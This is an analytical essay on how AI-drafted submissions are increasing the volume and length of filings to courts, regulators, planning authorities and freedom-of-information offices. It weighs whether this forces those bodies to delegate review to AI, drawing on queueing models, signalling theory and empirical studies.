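# When AI writes the submissions and AI helps review them: rising volume in comments, patents, courts and permits

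## The problem and the argument that it forces delegation

Regulators, patent offices, courts and planning authorities have to consider the documents people send them, and AI has made such documents easy to write. The Administrative Court, which hears challenges to public authorities' decisions in England and Wales, received 2,630 applications for judicial review in the first half of 2026, compared with 3,647 in all of 2025. *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* (Guy and Tomlinson, 2026) reports that the judge in charge of the court suspects people without lawyers are now using AI to help file claims.

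That is a judge's hunch, voiced at a June meeting with court users, and judicial review numbers have always gone up and down for many reasons. Guy and Tomlinson are interested in where the rise occurred. Many complaint schemes cost little or nothing to enter, while judicial review is a more demanding procedure, so one would expect easier writing to affect the complaint schemes more.

### What review bodies do, and what used to limit their work

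A review body is a public institution that takes in submissions and must consider them before it makes a decision or, at least, responds. A regulator invites comments on a draft rule, a patent office examines applications, a court rules on filings, and a planning authority hears from the neighbours of a proposed housing estate. All of them have some version of a duty to consider, which is a legal obligation to take account of what arrives, whoever or whatever wrote it. The duty gives people affected by a decision a hearing, and it brings officials facts they would otherwise lack, such as a neighbour's knowledge that the building site floods every winter. Courts can often overturn a decision if the body ignored a relevant point.

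The duty varies by institution. A court normally has to deal with every claim that meets its filing rules, while a regulator has to answer the substantial points that commenters raise and can give one answer to a thousand copies of the same letter. In either case, the duty usually depends on what a submission says, not on who wrote it. An objection drafted by a chatbot may still be a good one, and a body that rejected it unread would be taking a legal risk.

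No government staffed these bodies to hear from everyone entitled to write to them. To object, people had to find out that a procedure existed, learn its rules, write in passable official language and chase the reply, and many gave up along the way. Freedman (2026), in *Drowning in slop*, describes modern administrative states as full of processes that are hard to use, often on purpose, because the difficulty rations demand. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, compiled 84 recent surges in demand that officials or reputable outside sources attribute to AI. They reach a similar view, that the services under the worst strain had been resilient because they were hard to use, and had few limits on how much anyone could send.

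Language models reduce most of these burdens. They explain the rules in plain words, judge whether a person might be eligible, and write the letter. Earlier research had already found that easier access raises demand. Schmitz and colleagues note that when Boston introduced an app for requesting municipal services, reports rose by 33%. In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, the computer scientist Narayanan lists fifty kinds of interaction that AI has made nearly effortless, including public comments, patent applications and freedom-of-information requests.

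The old limit was never a fair one. Guillaud (2026), in *L’IA pour faire des économies dans le secteur public ?*, relays an estimate from *The Economist* that Britons could recover some £20 billion in benefits that they are due and do not claim. Part of any new volume, then, will come from people who had a good case all along and lacked the time or the vocabulary to make it. (Effort also told officials something about how much the sender cared, and cheap text weakens that signal too.)

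### Why a modest rise can swamp a body

Review capacity is the amount of material a body's staff can properly assess in a given time. Schmitz and colleagues observe that many public services run close to capacity because budgets are tight or the law requires them to keep overheads down. Queueing theory explains why running this close to capacity is dangerous.

In the simplest model, files arrive at random at an average rate λ, and a single reviewer, whose handling times also vary at random, can get through μ of them on average. In the long run the average time a file spends in the system, waiting included, is

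W = 1 / (μ − λ).

Suppose capacity is 100 files a week. With 80 arrivals a week, W is 1/20 of a week, about a quarter of a working day. With 99 arrivals, W is a full week, so a 24% rise in arrivals makes the average time 20 times as long. The average number of files in the system, λ multiplied by W, rises from 4 to 99. Above 100 arrivals a week, the formula no longer applies because the backlog keeps growing. At 110 arrivals a week, it grows by ten files a week, or 520 a year.

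Spare capacity matters so much because files arrive in clusters. A reviewer with a fifth of the week to spare clears each cluster before the next arrives, while one with only a hundredth to spare is still working through the last. Idle hours in a quiet week cannot be carried over to a busy one.

Longer submissions cause the same problem even when their number doesn't rise. If each file takes 25% longer to read, capacity falls from 100 files a week to 80, and a body that receives 80 a week has no spare capacity left. This may be the more common problem at present. Schmitz and colleagues classed 90% of their cases as surges in complexity and 60% as surges in number, with half showing both. In the German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

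The model is crude. Real bodies have many reviewers and can borrow staff or take urgent files first. At 99 arrivals a week, a short queue would also take years to grow to its new average. More importantly, the model treats capacity as fixed. Officials under pressure can read faster and less carefully, so a short queue doesn't prove that a body is coping.

British employment tribunals, which hear workers' claims against employers, illustrate a saturated queue. Freedman, drawing partly on *The Economist*, reports that the number of people filing complaints rose 39% in the year to March 2026 and that some hearings are now due in 2029. These figures fit the arithmetic well, but they don't show how much of the increase came from AI.

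### The argument in five premises

Commentators usually give the case for inevitable delegation in pieces. Put together, it runs like this:

1. AI makes submissions cheap to produce.
2. So more submissions arrive, and longer ones.
3. The review body can neither add enough staff to keep up nor refuse to read what it receives.
4. So it hands review to AI.
5. AI review draws in more AI-written submissions, which call for more AI review.

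The conclusion is that both sides delegate, that is, they let an AI system's output settle what a person would otherwise have judged. People then no longer actually make the decisions, even if an official still signs the letter.

The opening premise is hard to dispute, but the evidence for a rise in volume is only suggestive. Schmitz and colleagues say that their method supports no causal claims, and some of the series they plot began rising before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

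The argument depends most on premise 3, which also separates public bodies from the many private institutions with the same complaint. *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine, stopped taking stories in 2023 after a wave of machine-written ones, and reopened later. It could do so because a magazine has no duty to read what people send it. A court cannot close for a season while it works out what to do, so examples from publishing or hiring carry over to government less well than they seem to. Still, a duty to read every filing does not rule out limiting how many come in, and a body with that duty may be free to charge a filing fee.

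Premise 4 passes over the difference between using AI and delegating judgement to it. A body can use AI to group identical letters and leave every judgement to its staff, or it can let a system reject applications, and there are many arrangements in between. In 21 of the 84 cases, Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had adopted AI tools explicitly in response to the surge. Nearly all of these tools were limited to one step of the process, such as gauging sentiment in a large set of planning comments or spotting fake medical certificates. This use of AI falls well short of the delegation in the argument's conclusion.

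Premise 5 turns AI review from a one-off adjustment to an easier way of writing into a feedback loop. Farrell (2026), in *The downside of robot solutionism*, argues for the loop with the example of American health insurance, where doctors use chatbots to write to insurers who demand approval before a treatment. The physician Robert Wachter expected insurers to use AI to refuse what the doctors' AI had requested, round after round. The parallel is imperfect, since an insurer saves money with each refusal and a planning authority mostly does not.

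Farrell was answering an August 2026 editorial in *The Economist*, which urged the British government to prune procedural rights and rebuild the state around AI, with a planning system that could itself decide whether a housing scheme meets the code. Farrell objects that such plans assume citizens will accept the changes passively, when in practice they will look for another point at which to press their case. The editorial also treats handing decisions to AI as a policy that ministers should choose, which is an odd thing to urge if events were going to impose it anyway.

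*AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026), by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, is the best-known statement of the wider "arms race" view. It starts from *Clarkesworld* and finds the same pattern in courts, legislatures, newspapers, academic journals and hiring. Each system relied on the difficulty of writing to keep volume down. AI removed that difficulty, and the people receiving the submissions could not keep up. Many of them then turned to AI themselves. The essay defines an arms race as "rapid, adversarial iteration to apply a common technology to opposing purposes." Planning in Britain fits this definition. Guillaud recounts that the authorities have built tools that give a first opinion on whether a housing project complies with the law, and that for around fifty euros a service called Objector AI will read the planning documents,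 draft the legal objections and write a speech for the public meeting.

Schneier and Sanders are less gloomy than the phrase suggests. The rich have always been able to hire people to turn their views into persuasive prose, and Schneier and Sanders welcome a technology that gives everyone else the same help. A citizen who uses AI to tell a legislator about a real experience gains some power, but a lobbyist who uses the same software to invent a thousand such citizens takes power away from the public. They therefore want institutions to adopt AI tools that help with the load and limit fraud, though they concede that these defensive tools will never win outright. The essay gives many examples but no counts, so it shows that the pattern is widespread but not how strong it is anywhere. It also leaves open whether the benefits outweigh the harms, so it does not show that the outcome is forced.

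### Three meanings of "forced"

Much of the disagreement about delegation comes from the word "forced", which can mean that the law requires delegation, that nothing else would work in time, or that competition with AI users leaves no choice.

Legal compulsion is the easiest to check, by looking for a statute, procedural rule or judgment that requires a body to use AI or sets a standard that only AI could meet. Schmitz and colleagues instead report that laws often prevent automated decisions by government. A duty to consider could in principle push a body towards AI, if a court held that the body should have found the one decisive comment among a million and that software would have found it. But in general, the duty specifies what a body must take into account and leaves the method open.

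Most people who say that volume forces delegation seem to mean practical necessity: a body has a duty and a deadline, its staff cannot read all the files, and only AI lets it meet both. Testing this means comparing arrivals with review capacity, then looking at what other bodies did under similar pressure. If some coped by hiring, charging fees, redesigning forms or answering duplicate letters together, AI was one option among several, and the record so far favours that reading. In 14 of the 84 cases governments made submitting harder, and in 13 they redesigned some small part of the service. Japanese authorities blocked submissions to one consultation by IP address. Schmitz and colleagues conclude from earlier surges that such measures will probably stop most flooding, but they did not measure how well the recent ones worked, and they describe the strain to date as moderate. A body that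 receives 300 files a week may not have the same options as one that receives 99. Fees do little to reduce the length of submissions, and many jurisdictions prohibit charging people to apply for welfare.

Competitive pressure is different because it can affect people who have plenty of time. A company that drafts its patent applications by hand may lose ground to a rival that files five times as many, and a residents' group may feel at a disadvantage against a developer with better software. The question is whether the applications of those who don't use AI fail more often, or their objections count for less. That is plausible for submitters, but it is less obvious that review bodies do worse without AI, since a planning authority has no competitor that could take its work. The pressure on them would have to come indirectly, for instance from a finance ministry that compares the cost per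 case in two offices and cuts the budget of the slower one.

The five-premise argument uses more than one of these meanings. Its middle steps, on staff and the duty to read, concern practical necessity, while the loop in premise 5 depends largely on competition between the two sides. The argument doesn't establish a legal requirement. Someone could accept that submitters have to use AI to keep up with one another and still deny that the official who reads their submissions has to use it.

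### What is at stake

If people make decisions in name only, the loss may go beyond some bad decisions on planning or patents. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. On their account, institutions serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them openly, through votes and public input. Institutions also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and so have to keep them reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may be the more important reason, and they point to states that live on oil revenue, which need their citizens' taxes less and are freer to ignore them. If AI does the work that people used to do, the dependence weakens everywhere, and decision-makers who resist the change eventually lose their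 positions to those who accept it.

Review bodies involve both kinds of influence. A submission is a form of public input, and the official who reads it can notice that a rule makes no sense in the case at hand. Kulveit and colleagues expect the outward forms to survive. Consultations would still take place but matter less, and any human check on AI decisions might itself rely on more AI. Their thesis is a forecast about whole societies, based on incentives and historical analogy, so a few overloaded tribunals can neither confirm nor refute it. But they can show whether one of its mechanisms, the pressure on officials to step back, is operating where the law requires them to stay involved.

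Criticism of the thesis includes *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which examines the mechanisms behind such gradual scenarios. Sceptics expect slow, high-stakes sectors to keep people in charge, and Schmitz and colleagues give them some support, saying that public bodies adopt AI slowly and piecemeal and that operational collapse looks unlikely. They think it plausible that governments caught by a surge will instead use whatever they can deploy fastest, usually fees, caps and in-person appointments. People would still make the decisions, but many of the poorer and less digitally confident would no longer manage to request one.

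## Writing effort as a signal, and what cheap text does to it

The effort of writing kept the number of submissions down, and it also gave officials a hint about how seriously to take each one. An official reading a long, careful objection to a housing scheme could assume that its author had thought the matter worth an evening's work. Economists call such effort a costly signal. It is informative because making the effort is easier, or more worthwhile, for people with a good case than for everyone else.

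### When effort is informative

The idea comes from the study of hiring. The economist Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed how schooling could help an employer pick good workers even if it taught them nothing useful. *Signaling, Screening, and Information* gives a simple version. Two groups of people differ in productivity, and employers can see their education but not their productivity. A year of education is more expensive and more taxing for the less productive group. If the difference is large enough, only the more productive group will find the extra years worthwhile, and employers who pay graduates more will be right to expect more from them.

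Written submissions can work the same way. Suppose a serious hearing is worth 5 units of effort to anyone who gets one. A careful submission takes 2 units for a person with a good case, who has the facts and documents at hand, but 6 for a person with a weak case, who has to hunt for arguments and cover the gaps. The person with the good case gains 5 − 2 = 3 by submitting and does so, while the other would lose 1 and doesn't. The official can then infer from the care alone that the case is good.

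Now let AI cut both costs to a tenth, 0.2 and 0.6. A weak case still costs three times as much to write up as a good one, but its author now gains 4.4 by sending it. Everyone submits. If 30% of the people concerned have a good case, an official holding a careful submission knows only that it has a 30% chance of being good, which was already true before the post arrived. The signal depended on the value of a hearing lying between the two costs:

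cost for a good case < value of a hearing < cost for a weak case.

The ratio between the costs doesn't appear in that condition, so it can stay the same while the signal disappears.

Smaller reductions in writing effort weaken the signal less. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) argues that a signal collapses if AI lets senders who needed more effort act as easily as those who needed less, but keeps some of its power if AI merely halves the effort for both. The example shows the same pattern if the official can become sceptical. Suppose the value of a hearing is 5 multiplied by the probability the official assigns to the case being good. If a good case takes 1 unit of effort to write up and a weak case takes 3, weak cases come in until that probability falls to 60%, where a hearing is worth exactly the 3 units of effort a weak case takes. About two in seven weak cases are submitted, and a careful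 submission still raises the official's estimate from 30% to 60%. The signal vanishes only when a weak case takes less than 1.5 units to write up, which means AI has removed more than three-quarters of the original effort.

This leaves people with good cases worse off. When the official is sceptical, their net gain falls from 3 to 1.3, even though writing takes them a tenth of the effort. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) finds the same effect in a model of a professor who recommends students. AI cuts the effort of writing a strong letter from 4 to 1, employers trust strong letters less and hire fewer students, and the professor ends up worse off. A promise not to use AI would help if employers believed it, but they have no reason to.

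An employer can ignore cover letters, but an official with a duty to consider submissions has to deal with their points, however little the polish proves. The value of a hearing therefore stays closer to 5, and people with weak cases have more reason to keep submitting them. The official could demand submissions ten times as elaborate, which would bring the writing effort back to 2 and 6 and restore the signal, but someone would then have to read them.

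### Quality, feeling and the existence of a sender

The term "a good case" has so far covered everything an official might want to know, but effort could be evidence of three separate things: that the case has merit, that the sender cares about it, and that the sender exists.

Effort was always a rough guide to merit. A thousand people can sign a form letter with almost no effort, so the number of copies is no evidence that its argument is sound. The argument may still be excellent, but the official can find that out from a single copy. A paid lawyer's brief takes a great deal of effort, but a rich client can buy that effort for a bad case. A brief from a lawyer who works for a share of the winnings is better evidence, because that lawyer has a reason to turn weak cases away. Someone who types with difficulty or writes in a second language might need 7 units of effort to write up a good case,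 where a fluent neighbour would need 2, and so used to stay silent. AI help removes that extra effort, which had nothing to do with merit, and the official hears a good case they would otherwise have missed.

Strength of feeling affects the benefit side of the condition, because people who care more gain more from a hearing and so put up with trouble that indifferent people would not. *Undermining Mental Proof* gives the example of a sincere apology, which takes mental effort to write but which a simple prompt can now produce. Even a form letter showed that each signer cared enough to spend a minute on it. A personal-sounding letter from a chatbot may now take the same minute, so an official should not treat it as a sign of stronger feeling. Lawyers' fees were never a good measure of feeling, because a sum that a tenant would spend only in desperation is trivial to a developer. Length was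 also unreliable, since a disabled writer may have spent an hour on three lines. How much the loss of this signal matters depends on the institution. A patent examiner has no use for an applicant's passion, but a minister defending an unpopular rule may want to know how many people are angry and how angry they are.

Writing effort was weakest as proof that a real person existed. Long before chatbots, anyone with a list of names could send form letters under all of them. A lawyer's brief gives good assurance because the lawyer who signs it has a licence to lose, not because it took effort to write. An immigrant who drafts an appeal with AI is a real person, even if the prose seems machine-like. If officials treat such prose as a sign that no real person sent the appeal, their mistakes will mostly harm people like this. A body that needs to know whether a sender exists can check identity directly.

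### Evidence from a job site and from science

The best measurements of the effect on readers come from Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and freelancers bid with a price and a written proposal. In April 2023 the site gave some users a tool that wrote the proposal with one click. Employers could not see who had used it.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) analysed 5.8 million bids for about 114,000 web programming and marketing jobs from January to September 2023. It measured how well each proposal was tailored by its overlap in distinctive words with the job post. Only the more expensive membership plans included the AI writing tool, so the study used difference-in-differences to compare the change among workers who had access with the change among those who did not. Access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations, and use raised it by 1.31. Workers who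 had previously written the most generic proposals improved most. Access also seemed to raise the chance of a callback, meaning a private chat with the employer, by 5.2%, but that estimate failed the study's robustness checks.

In a simpler before-and-after comparison across all bids, the link between a tailored proposal and a callback weakened by 52% after the launch. This comparison has no control group, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier, so other AI tools may have caused some of the drop. Employers gave tailoring about 70% less weight in proposals written with the site's tool and 36% less in the rest. People who still wrote their own proposals therefore seem to have received less credit for tailoring too, although some proposals written without the site's tool may have come from ChatGPT. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past jobs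 and reviews, grew 22% stronger.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) covers a longer period on the same site, from January 2021 to July 2024, with 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications. A language model scored a large sample of proposals for how closely they were tailored to the job, and click records showed how long each worker spent reading the post and writing. Before ChatGPT, workers spent only about a minute and a half on average, but that effort was still a useful signal. Workers who spent more time tended to write better-tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to get a five-star result. A proposal one standard deviation better tailored raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as a bid $26 lower, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. By 2024 it was worth only about $15. Among proposals written with the site's tool, more time went with *less*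 tailoring, and tailoring no longer predicted a good result.

To estimate how this affects hiring, Galdin and Silbert built a structural model, a set of equations for how workers and employers choose, and fitted it to the data from before ChatGPT. They then simulated the same market as if writing took no effort and was therefore uninformative. Employers in the simulation hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%. The simulation assumes the signal has disappeared completely, but in the real market a tailored proposal kept some of its value.

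The two studies conflict less than they first seem to. Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that employers filled, in completion rates or in wages, and suggest that work histories partly made up for the lost signal. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, employers also fill nearly as many jobs as before, and the harm comes from which workers they hire. But Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible characteristics such as reputation explain only about 3% of the differences in ability, which would make work histories a poor substitute for the lost signal. Yet in their own data, the completion rate was almost the same after ChatGPT as before. If employers had been hiring much weaker workers, one might expect more failed jobs, unless AI was also helping those workers write the code.

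Effort was still informative. Cui and colleagues found that when the same worker spent about three minutes longer on an AI draft, the worker's chance of an offer was higher by two-thirds of the average offer rate. This is a correlation, and workers may have spent longer on jobs that suited them. Still, it suggests that the site's server logs held information that employers could no longer get from the text.

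Planning officers have no star ratings to fall back on. Most people who object to a housing scheme have never objected to one before, and giving more weight to known names would favour developers, their consultants and habitual litigants. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, raise a similar worry that journal editors who can't rely on the prose may judge a paper by its author's university instead.

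Their own evidence covers 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online before peer review, up to June 2024. They used word patterns in the abstracts to flag probable AI use, and measured the complexity of the writing by sentence and word length. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. So an editor who still took complex writing as a good sign would have been misled about the AI-assisted papers.

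Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the reversal. Their detector almost certainly misses authors who edit AI text heavily, so the flagged group probably includes a disproportionate share of careless authors, whose papers would be weaker even without AI. They also found that output grew most among researchers for whom English had been the greatest obstacle, so the tool that weakened a signal of merit also removed a handicap. After adopting AI, authors with Asian names at Asian institutions posted between 43% and 89% more papers, depending on the archive, compared with 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries.

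Not all readers adjust, though. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, despite the wide use of AI. On Freelancer.com, employers who had hired before the launch cut the weight they gave to tailoring by about half, while employers with no earlier hires cut it by little more than a quarter. Officials who seldom learn whether an objection was sound may also be slow to adjust, and could keep giving polished submissions more attention than they deserve.

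### Why a well-run body can still lose ground

*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) uses a mathematical model of scientific peer review in which the editor always makes the best possible choice. Even with such an editor, making papers easier to write can reduce verified knowledge in the model, meaning the scientific value that review is expected to establish.

Researchers in the model know how good their work is and the editor does not. The editor sees only a submission's scope, roughly how ambitious and elaborate it is, and announces in advance how much scrutiny each level of scope will receive. An hour of checking establishes more when the work is strong, so the editor would like to spend reviewers' time there. But weaker researchers would also like that scrutiny, and could get it by inflating their papers. To keep them from doing so, the editor must make sure that

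extra value to a weak researcher of the strong researcher's review ≤ extra cost of writing at the strong researcher's scope.

AI shrinks the right-hand side. The editor can respond by demanding still more scope from strong researchers, which takes reviewers more time to check. The editor can also make imitation less attractive by giving strong work less scrutiny than it merits and weak work more, or can treat everyone alike. All three responses use reviewers' time less productively. Achim proves that keeping a fixed gap between the two kinds of review eventually takes more reviewer time than any finite budget allows.

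Once writing is so easy that the effort no longer keeps anyone from submitting, making it easier still cannot help an editor, even under the best available policy. That policy would have worked at least as well slightly earlier, with the same hours of review and the same amount of verified knowledge, because imitating good work was harder then. Before writing becomes that easy, reducing the effort can help by letting more good work in.

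Reviewers in the model are volunteers who give less time when an average hour of reviewing achieves less, which makes the loss worse. In some versions of the model, the decline stops once the editor treats all researchers alike, and making writing even easier has no further effect. In others, the decline continues indefinitely.

The damage in this model occurs because the editor cannot observe quality directly. If the editor could, authors would gain nothing by inflating weak papers, and the editor could direct scrutiny to where it does the most good instead of using it to prevent imitation. Reducing the effort of writing would then only make it easier for people to take part, and verified knowledge would rise or stay level. The number of researchers never changes, which sets the model apart from those in which a growing volume of submissions makes reviewers less accurate, and from the queues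 in the first section.

Public bodies only partly resemble this editor. Their staff are salaried and can't withdraw their time as volunteers can. Tribunals don't announce that longer claims will get closer scrutiny, although officials may well look harder at submissions that seem serious. Public bodies can also judge the quality of some submissions more easily than others. A tax office can check a claim about income against its own records in seconds, so text that takes little effort to write does little harm there. Assessing a new legal argument requires someone with training.

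Achim assumes that AI reduces the effort of producing research but not the effort of reviewing it. If checking also improves, verified knowledge never falls as a result in his model, nor does it fall when reviewers have better information about quality before they begin. Fees that rise with scope can also replace the lost deterrent. His examples of better checking are automated tests of calculations, code and formal proofs, which would leave experts free to judge novelty and significance. The model therefore supports using machines to verify particular facts, but not to make the decisions.

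### Effort as a bad filter

Many people who study public services would dispute the assumption, made so far in this section, that the old signal was worth having. They call the time, paperwork and stress of dealing with the state "administrative burden", and they think it mostly kept out people with good claims. In their view, that was an injustice, and public bodies shouldn't regret losing it.

Economists have a defence of deliberate burdens such as waiting times, travel and form-filling, which they call ordeals. The classic version is Nichols and Zeckhauser's *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982). In its central example, quoted by Eyal and Herlitz, one person would get 100 units of benefit from a transfer and another only 10. An ordeal with a burden of 11 units deters the second person, while the first still comes out 89 ahead. In *Strategic Sorting*, Zeckhauser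 acknowledges that the burden itself is pure loss, since it yields no direct benefit to anyone else. It is justified only by steering scarce resources to the people who value them most, on the presumption that they will be more willing to bear it.

That presumption often fails. The example gives both people the same burden of 11. If illness or poor literacy raises it to 101 for the person with most to gain, the ordeal turns away the person it was meant to favour. *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting* (Hanna, Alatas and colleagues, 2012) makes the point about time. An hour in a queue costs a rich person more money but may hurt a poor person more, so theory alone can't settle whom the queue deters. The paper reports an experiment in 400 Indonesian villages with a cash programme for poor families. Asking people to apply improved targeting, but making them travel further to do so reduced applications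 without improving targeting any more.

In the earlier example, 30 of 100 people have good cases. Suppose a careful submission takes ten of those 30 people 7 units of effort instead of 2. Before AI, the review body received 20 submissions, all of them good, and the other ten people with good cases did not submit. After AI cuts the effort tenfold, all 100 people submit. If the body can assess every submission properly, ten more people get the hearing they deserved, and the critics of the old filter are right. If it can assess only 40, chosen at random, it will reach about 12 good cases, fewer than the 20 it used to find. It must be able to assess about 67 before people with good cases do better as a group than they did under the old, unfair system.

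A burden screens submissions well when it is light for people with a good case, whatever their income or education, and heavy for others. Official prose and long waits do badly by that standard. A request for specific evidence can do better. A neighbour whose garden floods every winter can easily supply dates and a photograph, but someone who has merely heard that flooding is a good objection cannot. AI can now invent the dates and produce a convincing photograph, so the request will keep working only if the authority checks some answers against its own flood records.

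## Whether AI has raised the number of submissions to government

Many public bodies report record numbers of submissions, as one would expect if writing takes less effort. But few record which submissions AI helped to write, so the evidence is mostly rising totals and officials' opinions about why they rose. The totals also don't show whether submissions have become longer.

### Eighty-four surges that someone attributed to AI

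Schmitz and colleagues made the widest search for evidence. They define "agentic flooding" as what happens when AI agents cause a surge in the volume or complexity of requests to a government service, and the surge substantially strains the service. An agent usually means software that carries out tasks with some independence, but this definition includes ordinary chatbots. In almost every case they found, a person had a chatbot write the text and then did the rest of the procedure themselves.

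The researchers had a language model search the web for candidate services in 12 countries and 13 areas of government, from tax to transport, and it suggested 2,288. A service qualified if AI could plausibly make submitting to it easier, there was evidence that demand had changed, and the government or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI. The first author reviewed the cases before they entered the dataset. Fewer than one in twenty candidates qualified, and most of the others were rejected because nobody had publicly attributed a change in demand to AI. The dataset includes Australian information requests, Brazilian disability benefits, Dutch objections to property valuations and American challenges to voter registrations.

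The dataset is better evidence of how widely people blame AI than of how much effect AI has had. Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases, and only outside sources did in the other 26. Schmitz and colleagues chart 12 services from 2018 to 2025, marking whether officials or outsiders made the attribution. News coverage has made stronger claims than the paper. A Ukrainian report, Сизов's *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* (2026), says volumes in most of the 84 cases stayed roughly flat until 2022 and then rose faster and faster. The dataset can't support that claim, because only 25 cases have volume figures over time.

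Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require many sources to have made the same mistake independently. But some official statements are not independent. The Northern Ireland Policing Board's *Using AI to help draft information requests* (2026) and East Sussex County Council's *Using AI to help draft information requests?* share whole sentences, including one about "seeing an increase in requests and secondary correspondence" apparently drafted by AI. Peters, in *Drowning in AI tide*, attributes the same words to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's freedom of information regulator. Both bodies probably adapted a template. Their staff may well agree with it, but the two notices are not separate observations of an increase.

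The Australian government cited a wave of AI-generated requests when it considered bringing back fees for information requests, but a government that dislikes answering such requests might be too quick to blame AI. Officials probably also miss some AI use. They can recognise a chatbot's prose in a long letter, but an AI-completed form with short fields looks like any other form.

### What the official counts show

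Freedom-of-information requests should be quick to multiply, because a requester needs little more than text and an email address. *Asking for more* (Rosenbaum, 2026) reports that UK government departments received 46,545 requests in 2025, up 21% from the year before. Rosenbaum thinks AI is probably one cause. The US Department of Justice's *Summary of Fiscal Year 2025 Annual FOIA Reports Published* reports a record 1,707,197 federal requests, up 13.7%. Agencies also processed a record number, but about 72,000 fewer than they received.

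Freedom of information requests in Ireland rose 11% in 2025, to 46,277. The Irish Office of the Information Commissioner's *2025 saw further increases in use of Freedom of Information* also reports that requests have grown 65% since the law changed in 2014. These figures imply growth of about 4% a year before 2025, so part of the latest increase may continue an old trend.

The Cabinet Office's *Freedom of Information statistics* (2025) recorded 23,547 freedom of information requests to British central government bodies in spring 2025, the most in any quarter to that point. Its *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026) counted 20,592 in the first three months of 2026, 10% fewer than a year earlier and the lowest first-quarter total since 2023. Chatbots did not become worse or harder to get in the meantime, so other factors must drive much of the movement in this series. The New Law Journal's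 *Freedom of information* (2025) reports that the official statistician traced most of the 18% rise in requests in 2024 to one body, the National Archives.

Local councils sound more alarmed than their figures suggest. Peters quotes the head of an association of council lawyers, who says that residents' use of AI has "exploded so quickly" that everyone is trying to catch up. In the same article, Telford and Wrekin Council reports 1,338 information requests in a year, up 6%, or about three extra requests every two weeks. The London borough of Merton reports a 7% rise.

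Complaints have risen more steeply. The Housing Ombudsman, which handles complaints about social housing in England, received 2,600 in 2022 and just over 7,000 in 2025, according to Сизов. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American agency that forwards complaints to banks and other firms, received 6.6 million in 2025, compared with about 3.2 million in 2024, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026). For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum obtained three years of monthly figures from a dozen British complaints bodies and found a broad upward trend. None of those bodies seems to have formally analysed AI's part in the rise. Rosenbaum suspects that AI has contributed, but calls the evidence "circumstantial and anecdotal".

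There is less evidence about appeals outside the courts. According to an opinion article in Computer Weekly, British benefit appeals have risen by more than 60% since 2022, when the first AI tools for benefits appeared. Peters reports that residents use chatbots to draft parking appeals, but doesn't say how many appeals are drafted this way.

### People, repeat submissions, length and rounds

A review body's workload can grow in four ways, and the annual totals capture only some of them:

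workload = people × submissions per person × rounds per submission × hours per round.

A round means one exchange, such as a request and its answer, or a demand for an internal review and the decision on it. Because the four quantities multiply, small increases in each can add up to a large one. Suppose a council handles 100 requests that take an average of 1.2 rounds each, at two hours a round, for a total of 240 hours. If requests rise by 6%, as in Telford, and the averages rise to 1.5 rounds and 2.5 hours, the work increases by 66% to about 398 hours, while the published count rises by only 6%. All these numbers except the 6% are invented, but the example shows how the council lawyers could be right to be alarmed even if the modest counts are accurate.

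Some evidence suggests that more people are writing in. Schmitz told TechCrunch, in an interview relayed by Сизов, that the vast majority of the cases involve people claiming something they are entitled to. If these people used to give up, they are new submitters. But the total number of submissions would be the same whether a thousand newcomers wrote once each or a hundred people wrote ten times each.

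The evidence for more submissions per person is mostly anecdotal. Beckett (2026), in *When AI meets weaponized incompetence*, describes building an agent to file document requests with the European Commission after months of being ignored or refused. Schmitz and colleagues found a few organised campaigns that sent information requests or voter-roll challenges in bulk, but most of their cases involved ordinary users acting in good faith.

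Longer and more complicated submissions are the best documented of the four, and they feature in most of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. The ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* relays practitioners' reports that AI-assisted requests can be very long and repetitive, cover more ground, and make it harder to tell what the person wants. Rising refusals may also be a sign of broader requests. British authorities can refuse a request that would cost too much to answer, and the political blog Guido Fawkes' *Right to Know Whitehall Becomes Even More Secretive Under Labour* (2026) cites Cabinet Office data showing that such refusals rose 45% in 2025, faster than requests did. The blog itself attributes the rise to departments becoming stricter.

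Errors in AI-generated requests create extra correspondence. *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests* (Markson, 2026) reports that some requests misquote the law or need a lot of clarification before staff can start on them. The requester may then use AI to read the reply and answer it at length. A lawyer quoted by Peters describes "an endless cycle of back and forth" on certain complaints. Local Government Lawyer reports that complaints to the ICO about information requests rose by more than 40% in 2025/26, to over 10,000. These are disputes that an authority's first answer failed to settle, but the total also depends on how many requests people made and how well authorities answered them. In Ireland, appeals to the commissioner have grown by 53% since 2014, more slowly than requests, but most of that period was before ChatGPT.

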